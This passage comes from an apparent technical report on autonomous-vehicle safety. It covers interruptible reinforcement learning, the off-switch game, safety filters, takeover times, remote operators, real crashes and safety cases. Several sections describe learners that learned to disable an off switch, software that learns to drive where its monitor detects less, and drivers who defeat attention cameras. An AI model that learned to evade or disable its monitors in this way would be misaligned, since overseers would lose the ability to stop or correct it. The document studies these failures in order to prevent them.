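Here r is the reward for the step, and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. The example ignores this discounting. At the crossing, both tables eventually contain 10 for driving on and 2 for waiting. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it estimates the main street at 10. Sarsa uses the action the taxi took, which the monitor chose half the time, so its estimate averages 6. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by replacing the action taken, in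 the update, with one drawn from the learner's own policy (its rule for choosing actions).

Which action the training log records matters just as much. Q-learning is unaffected by the stops only if the log records "wait" whenever the monitor made the taxi wait. If the log instead records the proposed action, "drive on", followed by a late arrival, the estimate for driving on falls to 6, and Q-learning also trains the taxi to take the side street.

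### Where a road vehicle departs from the proofs

The proofs assume a finite number of situations, each of which the learner can reach from any other. Real driving breaks the second assumption because a car cannot return to earlier situations after a fatal crash, although a simulator can reset the scene.

The learner must also keep trying every action in every situation, so training must sometimes skip an interruption. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance of skipping an interruption after n visits to a situation is 1/√n, or 1 in 100 after 10,000 visits. A non-overridable monitor intervenes every time, so developers can meet this condition only in simulation.

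Another assumption is that the reward is correct. Q-learning values the main street at 10 because it calculates the value as if the taxi will drive on at the crossing. This is desirable only if the reward includes the harm of hitting someone.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover versions that store their values in tables, while driving software uses neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the total reward, can easily be given the same property.

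*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) gives a reason for doubt. Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a simple grid game where a supervisor could stop the learner from moving unless the learner first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa like the repaired one did not disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward, learned to disable it.

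In a second game, drinking whisky earned the learner a small reward but made many of its later moves random. The two algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. Software trained to ignore every change to its commands may therefore also fail to allow for worn brakes.

### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that is indifferent to interruptions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for conditions under which a robot does better by letting a person stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

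Suppose a taxi could manoeuvre around an obstacle. Its software estimates an 80 per cent chance that the manoeuvre is worth 10 points to people and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the taxi refers the decision to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the manoeuvre only when it is good for people, so referring the decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average.

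If she is wrong with probability e in either direction, asking is worth 8 − 14e, so it is better than acting at once if she errs less than 43 per cent of the time. But if the taxi estimates a 99 per cent chance that the manoeuvre is good, asking is better only if she errs less than about 3 per cent of the time. Deference is therefore optimal when the machine's estimate is uncertain and the person is reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of an unreliable person is a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car, who should not have an off switch.

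The benefit of asking disappears if the machine treats the person's decisions as random. If she stopped half of all manoeuvres regardless of their merit, asking would be worth 1 point and acting immediately would be worth 2. Under the reward in the route example, the machine would treat the monitor's stops as bad luck instead of as information about a pedestrian.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people with limited rationality, and warns against learned models that don't account for uncertainty. Much driving software is trained to maximise a fixed reward or imitate recorded driving, so it does not explicitly represent uncertainty about what people want. The game also assigns a stopped robot a value of zero, which is wrong for a car on a level crossing, and assumes the person has time to answer, which may not hold in driving.

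A non-overridable monitor removes the option of acting without permission, at least for the actions it checks. The game is more relevant to remote assistance, where a taxi's software often decides whether to request help and may never do so if it is wrongly 99 per cent confident.

### Add the monitor after training

Researchers call a monitor that corrects a learner's actions a shield or a safety filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that removes unsafe actions from the list before the learner chooses. A shield can also act after the learner chooses, replacing an unsafe choice, as a safety monitor in a car does.

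Developers can train the software without the shield and add it before deployment. The argument for this is that the software cannot learn to evade or rely on a shield that was absent during training, and that engineers can see how dangerous its proposals are before anything corrects them. The shield isn't needed in a simulator, because crashes there hurt nobody.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield, or safety monitor, added at deployment may force the system into safe but poor behaviour. Software trained without the monitor may also propose the same unsafe action again as soon as the monitor releases control, so the car brakes, starts and brakes again. Engineers call this chattering, and it adds to the needless braking that tempts companies to weaken the monitor.

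Some developers put safety into the training objective instead. *DriveSafer* (2026) trains an end-to-end driving model with added penalties for predicted collisions and for leaving the drivable area. In training, the collision penalty uses the true positions of other road users, but on the road the model has to estimate their movements. These penalties may well reduce the number of dangerous proposals, but like any rule that exists only in training, they can't replace a monitor.

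### Train with the monitor active

Developers who train the software on a real vehicle need some protection from the start. The software can also learn from what happens after each intervention how to drive well under the limits.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not reduce performance. If developers train and deploy the software with the same perfect filter, the best policy it can learn performs as well in the long run as the best policy that is always safe. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. No real monitor is that precise. The proof also requires the filter to stay the same over time, so it doesn't apply when a manufacturer updates the monitor without retraining the software.

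The idea was tested on a simulated three-wheeled robot that had to avoid pillars and walls. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the robot could stop safely. With this filter, the robot committed no safety violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and performed at least as well as it did with the unfiltered methods. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations. Neither task included other traffic.

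Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) come closer to real driving in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Their filter checks whether all the vehicles could still brake to a standstill along their routes without colliding. In simulation, they use it both to train the software and to correct its actions after training. In a simulation based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles over 115 km, the filtered software had no collisions and its median travel time was 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers'. But the guarantee assumes that every vehicle cooperates and shares its position and route without delay, and pedestrians do not broadcast their routes.

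The main danger of training with the monitor is that the software comes to depend on it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots with a safety filter and then removed it. Robots trained with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, then collided in 98 per cent of episodes. During training, the filter had replaced many unsafe proposals with the same safe action, so the algorithm rated those proposals by the safe action's result. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of how to escape one.

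This dependence undermines the argument for splitting a safety requirement between the planner and the monitor, because each must be able to meet the requirement on its own. In effect, the car now relies on the monitor for ordinary braking and has no backup when the monitor misses something.

Gadipudi and colleagues reduced the software's dependence on the filter by training it only on the actions the robots actually carried out and by having it imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions. Robots that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600 at 95 per cent confidence. Versions that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8 per cent of episodes. The robots were disc-shaped, so these figures don't transfer to cars, but a car developer can run the same test in simulation by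 switching off the monitor.

### Penalise interventions

Developers can also deduct points whenever the monitor steps in. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that a penalty based on the squared difference between the proposed and corrected actions worked best. The argument is that software that has learned the best policy under such a penalty never proposes anything the monitor would correct, so every proposal is safe. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) uses a harsher method, ending a racing car's training episode when the car's heading differs too much from the planned line.

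The argument assumes that the filter catches every unsafe action. A real monitor misses some, and the penalty gives the software no reason to avoid those. In the earlier example, the planner proposes 1,000 dangerous paths per million kilometres and the monitor misses one. If training removes 90 per cent of the paths that the monitor catches and none of those it misses, interventions fall to about 100, but the one missed path still reaches the road. The danger on the road may even increase if the software, like the taxi on the side street, learns to drive where the monitor misses more.

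Fewer interventions therefore may or may not mean that the driving software has improved. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting vehicle's planner heavily at first and much less later, while the episodes became longer. The planner probably did improve, but the number of corrections alone could not show that.

In simulation, penalizing the danger itself is better, because the simulator tracks the position of every pedestrian, including those behind the vans. The side street then loses its advantage whether or not the monitor detects anyone.

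### Keep interventions out of the learning signal

If developers worry that the software will learn to avoid the monitor, they can use an algorithm that ignores interventions, such as Q-learning with the executed actions in the log. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends training the part of the software that estimates values on the executed action. This conflicts with penalising interventions, because the penalty must be linked to the action the software proposed. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore stores both actions, using the proposed one to train the policy and the executed one to train its model of the world.

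If the monitor always stops the taxi before it reaches a pedestrian, the training data contain no collisions, so the software may never learn that driving on is dangerous and may keep proposing it.

Deleting the interrupted trips is worse. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this probably introduces its own bias. If the monitor intervenes mostly in heavy traffic, the remaining trips are the easy ones, and the software learns that the main street is nearly always clear.

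### How each choice shows in driving data

An engineer can look for the characteristic failure of each choice by comparing successive software versions with the monitor on and, in simulation, off.

| Training choice | Interventions over successive versions | With the monitor off in simulation | Other signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor added afterwards | Frequent, often at the same places | As many dangerous proposals as before the monitor was added | Repeated braking and restarting |
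| Monitor active in training | May fall or stay high | Many more collisions | The software brakes late or leaves braking to the monitor |
| Interventions penalised | Fall quickly | Near-misses fall much less than interventions | More driving where the monitor detects little; needless hesitation |
| Interventions kept out of the signal | Hardly fall | Dangerous proposals persist | Few near-misses in the training data |

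To judge near-misses, the engineer needs measurements that don't come from the software or the monitor, such as the simulator's true positions or readings from a separate set of sensors on test cars. Otherwise, the data will omit any pedestrian that both failed to detect.

### Two meanings of "override"

Safety engineers believe that software overrides a monitor because the two are not independent. They separate the two, as described earlier, and can test that separation without knowing how the software was trained. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, focus more on which behaviour the reward reinforces. They worry that the software will learn whatever behaviour reduces the monitor's effect, even if the monitor has its own computer and power supply.

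*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a safety filter that becomes stricter or more lenient depending on how confident the driving software is. In preliminary tests on F1TENTH cars, a small-scale racing platform, it matched the lap times of the most lenient fixed filter inside the operational design domain and the safety of the strictest one outside it. But a safety engineer would object that the driving software controls a setting of its own monitor. An alignment researcher would add that if developers later train the software for faster laps with the filter active, they may reward it for being confident.

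The evidence from real vehicles mostly supports the engineers. Before the Uber crash in Tempe, people had switched off emergency braking, and in the Cruise crash, the car responded based on wrong data. There is no sign in either case that training had taught the software to avoid a safeguard.

The evidence for the alignment researchers' concern comes from grid games and simulated robots. No published case seems to exist of a road vehicle whose software learned to avoid its monitor. This is weak reassurance, because companies rarely publish their intervention logs, and from the outside such a vehicle would look like one that needs fewer interventions because it drives better.

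## Test whether human supervisors can do the part left to them

A safety monitor and well-trained driving software still leave some work to people. A driver has to catch what a Level 2 feature misses, a fallback user has to take over on request, and a remote operator has to answer a stopped taxi's request for guidance. Manufacturers often describe these duties in words such as "monitor and intervene", which are too vague to test. To find out whether people can perform a duty, engineers have to break it into steps, determine how much time the situation allows, and test it with ordinary users.

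### Four steps within one time limit

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. If the right response is to brake, all four steps have to fit into the time before the last moment at which braking still works:

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act ≤ (D − v²/2a) / v

Here D is the distance to the hazard when the alert sounds or the hazard becomes visible, v is the speed and a is the deceleration from braking. Suppose a Level 3 car at 130 km/h requests a takeover 500 metres before a closed lane, and the driver brakes at 4 m/s². Braking takes 163 metres, so she has 9.3 seconds for the four steps. If spray shortens the sensors' range and the request comes at 250 metres, she has 2.4 seconds. Her duty under the manual is the same in both cases, but few people who are reading could fulfil it in 2.4 seconds.

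| Step | What she must do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Perceive the alert and look up | Time until her eyes are on the road |
| Understand | Know that the lane is closed and whether the next one is free | Her answers when the simulator freezes and the screen goes blank |
| Decide | Choose between braking and changing lanes | Whether the choice suits the traffic |
| Act | Brake or steer effectively | Time to the first deliberate input, then the smallest gap to other vehicles |

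A testable requirement could be, "At least 99 in 100 users shall complete all four steps within 9.3 seconds while reading." To support this with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer needs to test 299 different people without a single failure, far more than most takeover experiments include.

A checklist would be much cheaper than an experiment. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two for Article 14 of the AI Act. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. In an experiment, overseers would supervise the system for a set time while testers count the errors they catch. Langer and colleagues warn that oversight may pass a checklist without working, while experiments are expensive and their results may not transfer to other settings. They suggest combining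 the two. For vehicles, a checklist is adequate for equipment, such as whether the alert is audible, but only an experiment can show that someone responds to it in time.

### Average takeover times and slow drivers

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured take-over time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long people take when they don't need to hurry.

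Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover times on average. Drivers who took over for the second time were a second faster than on their first attempt, so test participants who have practised do not represent well an owner whose car has not made a request for six months. Drivers also responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, although few studies made this comparison. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

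Average takeover times are a poor basis for a safety limit. In a 2020 presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang point out that individual times could be much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to read a newspaper or monitor the system, then to take over with no time pressure. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The simulated speed was 70 mph (Claims Journal, 2017), at which a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

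That driver might have been faster in an emergency, so 25.7 seconds doesn't show how quickly people can respond. But a fallback user who hears a calm chime may not realize there is an emergency.

The slowest takeovers matter even when the average time is short. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which young drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for response times, about 1 driver in 125 would need more than 10 seconds. In a country with 100,000 takeovers a day, about 800 would take that long.

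Almost all of Zhang and colleagues' studies used simulators, and real cars may give different results. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so this average is a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading a newspaper would take over.

### Whether 10 seconds is enough

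UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives a driver 10 seconds to take over, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) cites work in which about 7 seconds was acceptable and more than 10 gave the best results. It also cites a study that found 10 seconds may be too short for people reading or using a tablet.

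The UK's Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a test of this 10-second limit with 97 people in two simulators. Each person made eight trips, doing things such as watching a film, playing Tetris, solving a puzzle and pretending to eat popcorn. After two to four minutes, the car requested a takeover because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared. Small actions, such as putting the lid back on a pen, could delay participants. Some exceeded the limit, which nobody had told them about.

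Faster takeovers were sometimes worse than slower ones. People with phones often started driving quickly but kept using them. Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request to take over and mainly looked at the road and the speedometer. A manufacturer that measures only the time to the first steering movement would count a takeover as successful even if the driver was still using a phone.

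*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates immediate reactions, such as looking up or pressing the mode switch, from slower conscious ones. Engineers should therefore measure takeover time from the takeover request until the driver both controls the car and understands the traffic.

*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), a study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested 30 people on public roads. Each received four requests to take over after about five or six minutes of automated driving. Drivers' attention to the road returned to the level of manual driving 15 seconds after a request. Some first looked down at the instrument cluster, probably because the message was there.

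The table converts these times into distance at 130 km/h.

| Time | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | Average of the mean takeover times in 129 studies | 98 m |
| 10 s | Usual minimum wait before a Level 3 lane-keeping car begins to stop | 361 m |
| 15 s | Attention to the road back to normal in real traffic | 542 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest takeover without time pressure | 928 m |
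| 40 s | Longest time to regain stable control in a simulator study cited by Hua and colleagues | 1,444 m |

No car's sensors can inspect a lane 928 metres ahead, so a car can't warn the slowest driver early enough about a sudden hazard and has to deal with it itself. Planned handovers are easier because a map can show a motorway exit several minutes in advance.

Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve when drivers get more time than they need, but worsen when the surplus is too large, and they cite evidence that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. This is attractive, but it makes safety depend on another prediction. If the camera system misclassifies a drowsy driver as alert, she gets the shortest warning when she needs the longest. A manufacturer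 could limit this risk by using the prediction only to lengthen the 10 seconds.

### The seconds after a takeover

With Level 2, the driver often takes over without a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 such takeovers from 364 drivers on real roads. Excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at junctions left 6,206 cases in which the car was following its lane or another vehicle. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the feature switched off.

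The danger often continued to grow after the feature switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at that moment. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5 per cent of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the feature switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the feature switched off.

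This result is a good argument for keeping the safety monitor active through the handover, because a monitor that switches off with the driving feature does so about a second before the gap is most dangerous. The result doesn't show that taking over made the situation worse. Drivers tend to intervene because a gap is shrinking, and it keeps shrinking until the brakes have slowed the car enough. The drivers were also not a random sample, since many had contributed recordings from their own cars.

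### What driver monitoring can and can't detect

A camera that watches the driver is the usual remedy for slow reactions and inattention. In April 2023, the UK approved Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks their gaze. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, objected that such a system relies entirely on the camera to detect inattention, so the camera would have to be perfect.

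Even a good camera leaves some inattention undetected. If a driver is inattentive for 10 per cent of a trip and the camera misses 5 per cent of that time, 18 seconds of inattention go undetected in every hour, during which a car at 130 km/h covers 650 metres. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the feature needs the driver to intervene. If it makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, at a moment unrelated to her attention, a mistake will coincide with undetected inattention about once in 200,000 hours. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that an attentive driver always responds in time, and drivers become slower to react to mistakes when their car rarely makes them.

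Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring. Koopman lists weights on the steering wheel that imitate hands, sunglasses that hide the eyes, and phones held above the wheel so that the driver seems to be looking at the road. Hua and colleagues cite studies of Level 3 in which people slept, left the driver's seat or drove under the influence. One of these studies found that 3.38 per cent slept, which is common enough that designers should treat sleep as a normal condition.

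Koopman argues that monitoring should help the driver stay attentive as well as measure her attention, and should prevent operation if she isn't attentive. After a crash attributed to inattention, he would ask whether the monitoring detected the inattention and whether the car then reduced the risk, for example by slowing down. An assessor can check both before the first car is sold, using test drivers who look away, close their eyes and wear sunglasses.

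He also distinguishes limitations that a driver can understand from those she can't. A feature that never stops for red lights may be safer than one that stops for nearly all of them, because the driver knows she must always stop for them herself. He considers a swerve too fast for an ordinary person to correct a design defect, not a failure of supervision.

In 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including their driver monitoring and alerts. It rated 11 poor and none good. The safeguards on the market therefore fell well short of what was needed to keep drivers as attentive as the makers assumed.

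### The Tesla Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States because the controls on its Level 2 Autopilot feature might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the Autosteer steering function outside suitable roads, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

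In April 2024, NHTSA published its findings from a review of 956 crashes. It identified 211 in which the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal. For 109 crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate when the hazard became visible, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for the freedom the feature gave drivers.

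At the same time, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's own tests had given it concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. To judge such a remedy, a regulator needs to compare how long drivers look away and how often they crash per kilometre with the feature active, before and after the update, and not just confirm that every car received it.

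### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental ADS and one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report.

The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at roughly 70 km/h. It never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement. It therefore could not predict that she would continue into the car's lane.

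At 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS detected that a collision was imminent and did nothing for a second. Uber had built in this delay because the software often detected hazards that were not there, and braking hard for each one would also have been dangerous. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard, and the operator was supposed to act if it was real. But the ADS gave her no alert until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about four metres from Herzberg. It then began to slow the car only gently, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent the collision.

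If the car had braked fully, at 7 m/s², from the moment the ADS recognised the danger, and the brakes had taken hold at once, the impact speed would have been about 25 km/h instead of 63 km/h. Volvo's emergency braking system might have done better, but Uber disabled it during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

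The operator was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one months earlier. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the footage.

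Uber thus made one person responsible for the emergency braking it had removed from the car, without giving her a timely alert or reliably checking that she was paying attention. The answer to both of Koopman's questions is no. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, returned to using two operators and began monitoring them in real time. Three of these changes reduce reliance on one person's attention, and Uber could have made all of them before the crash.

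### Delay and limited view for remote operators

A remote operator's response time includes transmission delays. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach her, she needs 1.5 seconds to respond, and her command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the car. At 50 km/h, the car travels 25 metres in that time, more than the 16 metres available in the earlier example of the pedestrian behind the van. However good the connection, a remote operator can therefore help only a vehicle that has stopped or can stop safely while it waits.

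Manufacturers should test the connection where vehicles are likely to request help, such as on a street full of spectators using their phones. They should report the slowest responses as well as the average. A frozen image is worse than a missing one, because the operator may not notice that it is old. Each image should therefore include its age, and the vehicle should reject any instruction based on an image that is too old.

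The operator also sees only what the cameras show and can't lean forward to look around a van. The company can test her judgement with recorded scenes whose correct answer it knows, such as a school bus with sun on its lamps. For some scenes, the right answer should be "I can't tell", and operators should know that this answer is acceptable. The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin may have meant no harm and quite possibly had a poor image to work from, so the company should test its displays together with its staff.

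### How many remote operators a fleet needs

Staffing is easy to calculate on a normal day. The following figures are illustrative. A fleet has 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle makes 2 requests an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. The average number of busy operators is

1,000 × 2 × 30 / 3,600 = 16.7.

So 17 operators are just enough on average, but requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 80 seconds with 17 operators and 3 seconds with 20.

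If something unusual raises the rate to 20 requests per vehicle per hour of driving, the same calculation gives 167 operators. If only 20 are on duty, they can complete 40 requests a minute. Each released vehicle drives for about three minutes before it needs help again, so only about 120 vehicles are moving at any time. Another 20 are receiving help, and the other 860 are waiting, each for more than 20 minutes. The fleet reaches this condition within about ten minutes.

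A remote operations centre therefore works well while its vehicles' problems are independent but fails when one event affects them all, and its average performance doesn't show this limit.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, where some blocked other vehicles, and the company suspended its service.

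Waymo said it designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests rose suddenly and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

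Requesting confirmation was a sensible safeguard for one car at one broken signal, but it contributed to congestion when hundreds of cars did it. Waymo's remedy was to have the cars ask less often. This removes a human check, so Waymo should be able to show that its cars can safely cross junctions without working signals on their own. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence, but an outsider would need to know how many involved a remote assistant.

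Lost connections can stop a fleet too. Wired reported that nearly 60 Cruise cars in San Francisco stopped in June 2022 after losing contact with a company server. More operators would not have helped, because the cars couldn't reach them.

A specification could require that "99 per cent of requests receive an answer within 30 seconds at ten times the normal rate" and that "a vehicle without an answer after 60 seconds shall leave the junction if its constraints allow". The company can test both requirements in a simulation with real operators and a sudden surge of requests. The company should also sort the queue by danger, so that a taxi on a level crossing gets an answer before one outside a restaurant.

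### Whether the person is there to take the blame

Critics suspect that some of these duties have little to do with safety. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

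The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description fairly well. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly responsible, because she had been watching a television show, but she had not chosen the one-second delay or disabled the Volvo's brakes.

The public also tends to blame the driver. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Siebert and colleagues found that people put most of the blame on the driver even when they recognised that automation had made it harder for her to prevent the crash. Carsten considers it a basic ethical problem that a person remains responsible for the system's errors on the grounds that she should have noticed them.

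Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't solve this, because it sets no success rate for overseers. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could afterward justify its own as the best one possible.

People can still handle cases that no constraint anticipates. A monitor that enforces stopping distance has no rule for smoke in the cabin, a passenger having a heart attack, or a wedding crowd blocking the street. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had an image of her legs but didn't interpret it correctly. Almost anyone who saw that image in time would have kept the car still. In Wang and Zhou's study, drivers also often acted before the feature switched off. Removing people to spare them blame would leave some victims without anyone to help them.

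Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different tasks. People handle unusual problems well when they have time to think, but they do badly when a problem comes suddenly after hours of uneventful driving. A company that gives someone the second kind of task should have to show, before any crash, that ordinary people can do it. If 30 out of 100 attentive volunteers fail in a simulator, the company shouldn't blame someone who fails at the same task on the road.

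## Judge the safety case at approval and after each software update

A safety case is a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer builds it from evidence about the software, the monitor and the people, and an assessor decides whether to believe it. One claim might be, "The driving software cannot override the constraint that keeps the vehicle stopped after a collision." This claim, Example C from the priority table, is a good one to start with because the monitor has to interpret very little. It detects an impact and holds the brakes until the people and self-checks on a fixed list release them.

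### Five sub-claims and the findings that would defeat them

The assessor should first have the manufacturer state which software version the claim covers and who may release the hold. The claim then splits into five smaller ones. Much of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault, such as a cut cable or a false message, and record what the vehicle does.

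| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass: during the hold, no command from the driving software moves the car | Design analysis of every connection to the motor, brakes and steering; fault injection with "drive" commands in every mode | A parking or diagnostic mode still moves the car |
| Alteration: the driving software cannot release the hold or change its settings | Proof that only the listed releases end the hold; fault injection with corrupted memory and repeated old messages | The hold disappears when the computer restarts |
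| Inputs: the driving software does not supply, filter or delay the data that starts or ends the hold | Design analysis of each signal from sensor to monitor; track test with a dummy while the driving software reports "no collision" | The car drives on because the driving software classified the impact as minor |
| Timing: the hold takes effect before the car can set off again | Calculated longest delay; fault injection that overloads the processor; times from track tests and from collisions on the road | The car moves first in a single run |
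| Fallback: the car stays where it is if the monitor, its power or one brake fails | Fault injection on each power supply; track test on the steepest slope in the operational design domain | The car rolls when it loses power |

The Cruise crash gives real figures for the timing row. A monitor that reacted to the impact would have had 1.83 seconds to apply the hold, while one that waited for the car to stop would have had 0.05 seconds. The assessor should therefore ask which event the time is measured from.

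One finding from the right-hand column defeats the claim, however much evidence the middle column contains. The assessor should therefore begin by trying to produce those findings. The assessor should also ask how hard the manufacturer tried, because a company that ran only tests it expected to pass has learned little about bypasses.

The driving software can also effectively decide when a person releases a hold. If it selects which camera images reach the remote operator, or sends her the message "minor contact, nobody nearby", she may end the hold based on that information. The analysis of inputs has to include what appears on her screen.

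The claim that the driving software cannot override the constraint can hold even when the constraint fails to protect anyone, such as when the monitor misses a gentle collision. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about how often the monitor detects a collision, with its own tests.

### What Regulation No. 185 requires

According to Connected Automated Driving, UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, requires a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence. For Example C, a claim might be that the hold survives a restart, and the evidence might be 500 restarts. The argument has to be a reason to believe that those restarts cover every way the computer can restart. If the testers used the power button all 500 times, the evidence doesn't cover a restart after a flat battery.

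The draft of GTR No. 26, the regulation's counterpart, contained a rule close to Example C. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes a requirement for "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. It objects that in many places no such agent will arrive quickly. The rule specifies what the car must do but not which component must make it do so. A manufacturer could meet it with trained driving software alone, and retraining could change whether that software keeps the car stationary.

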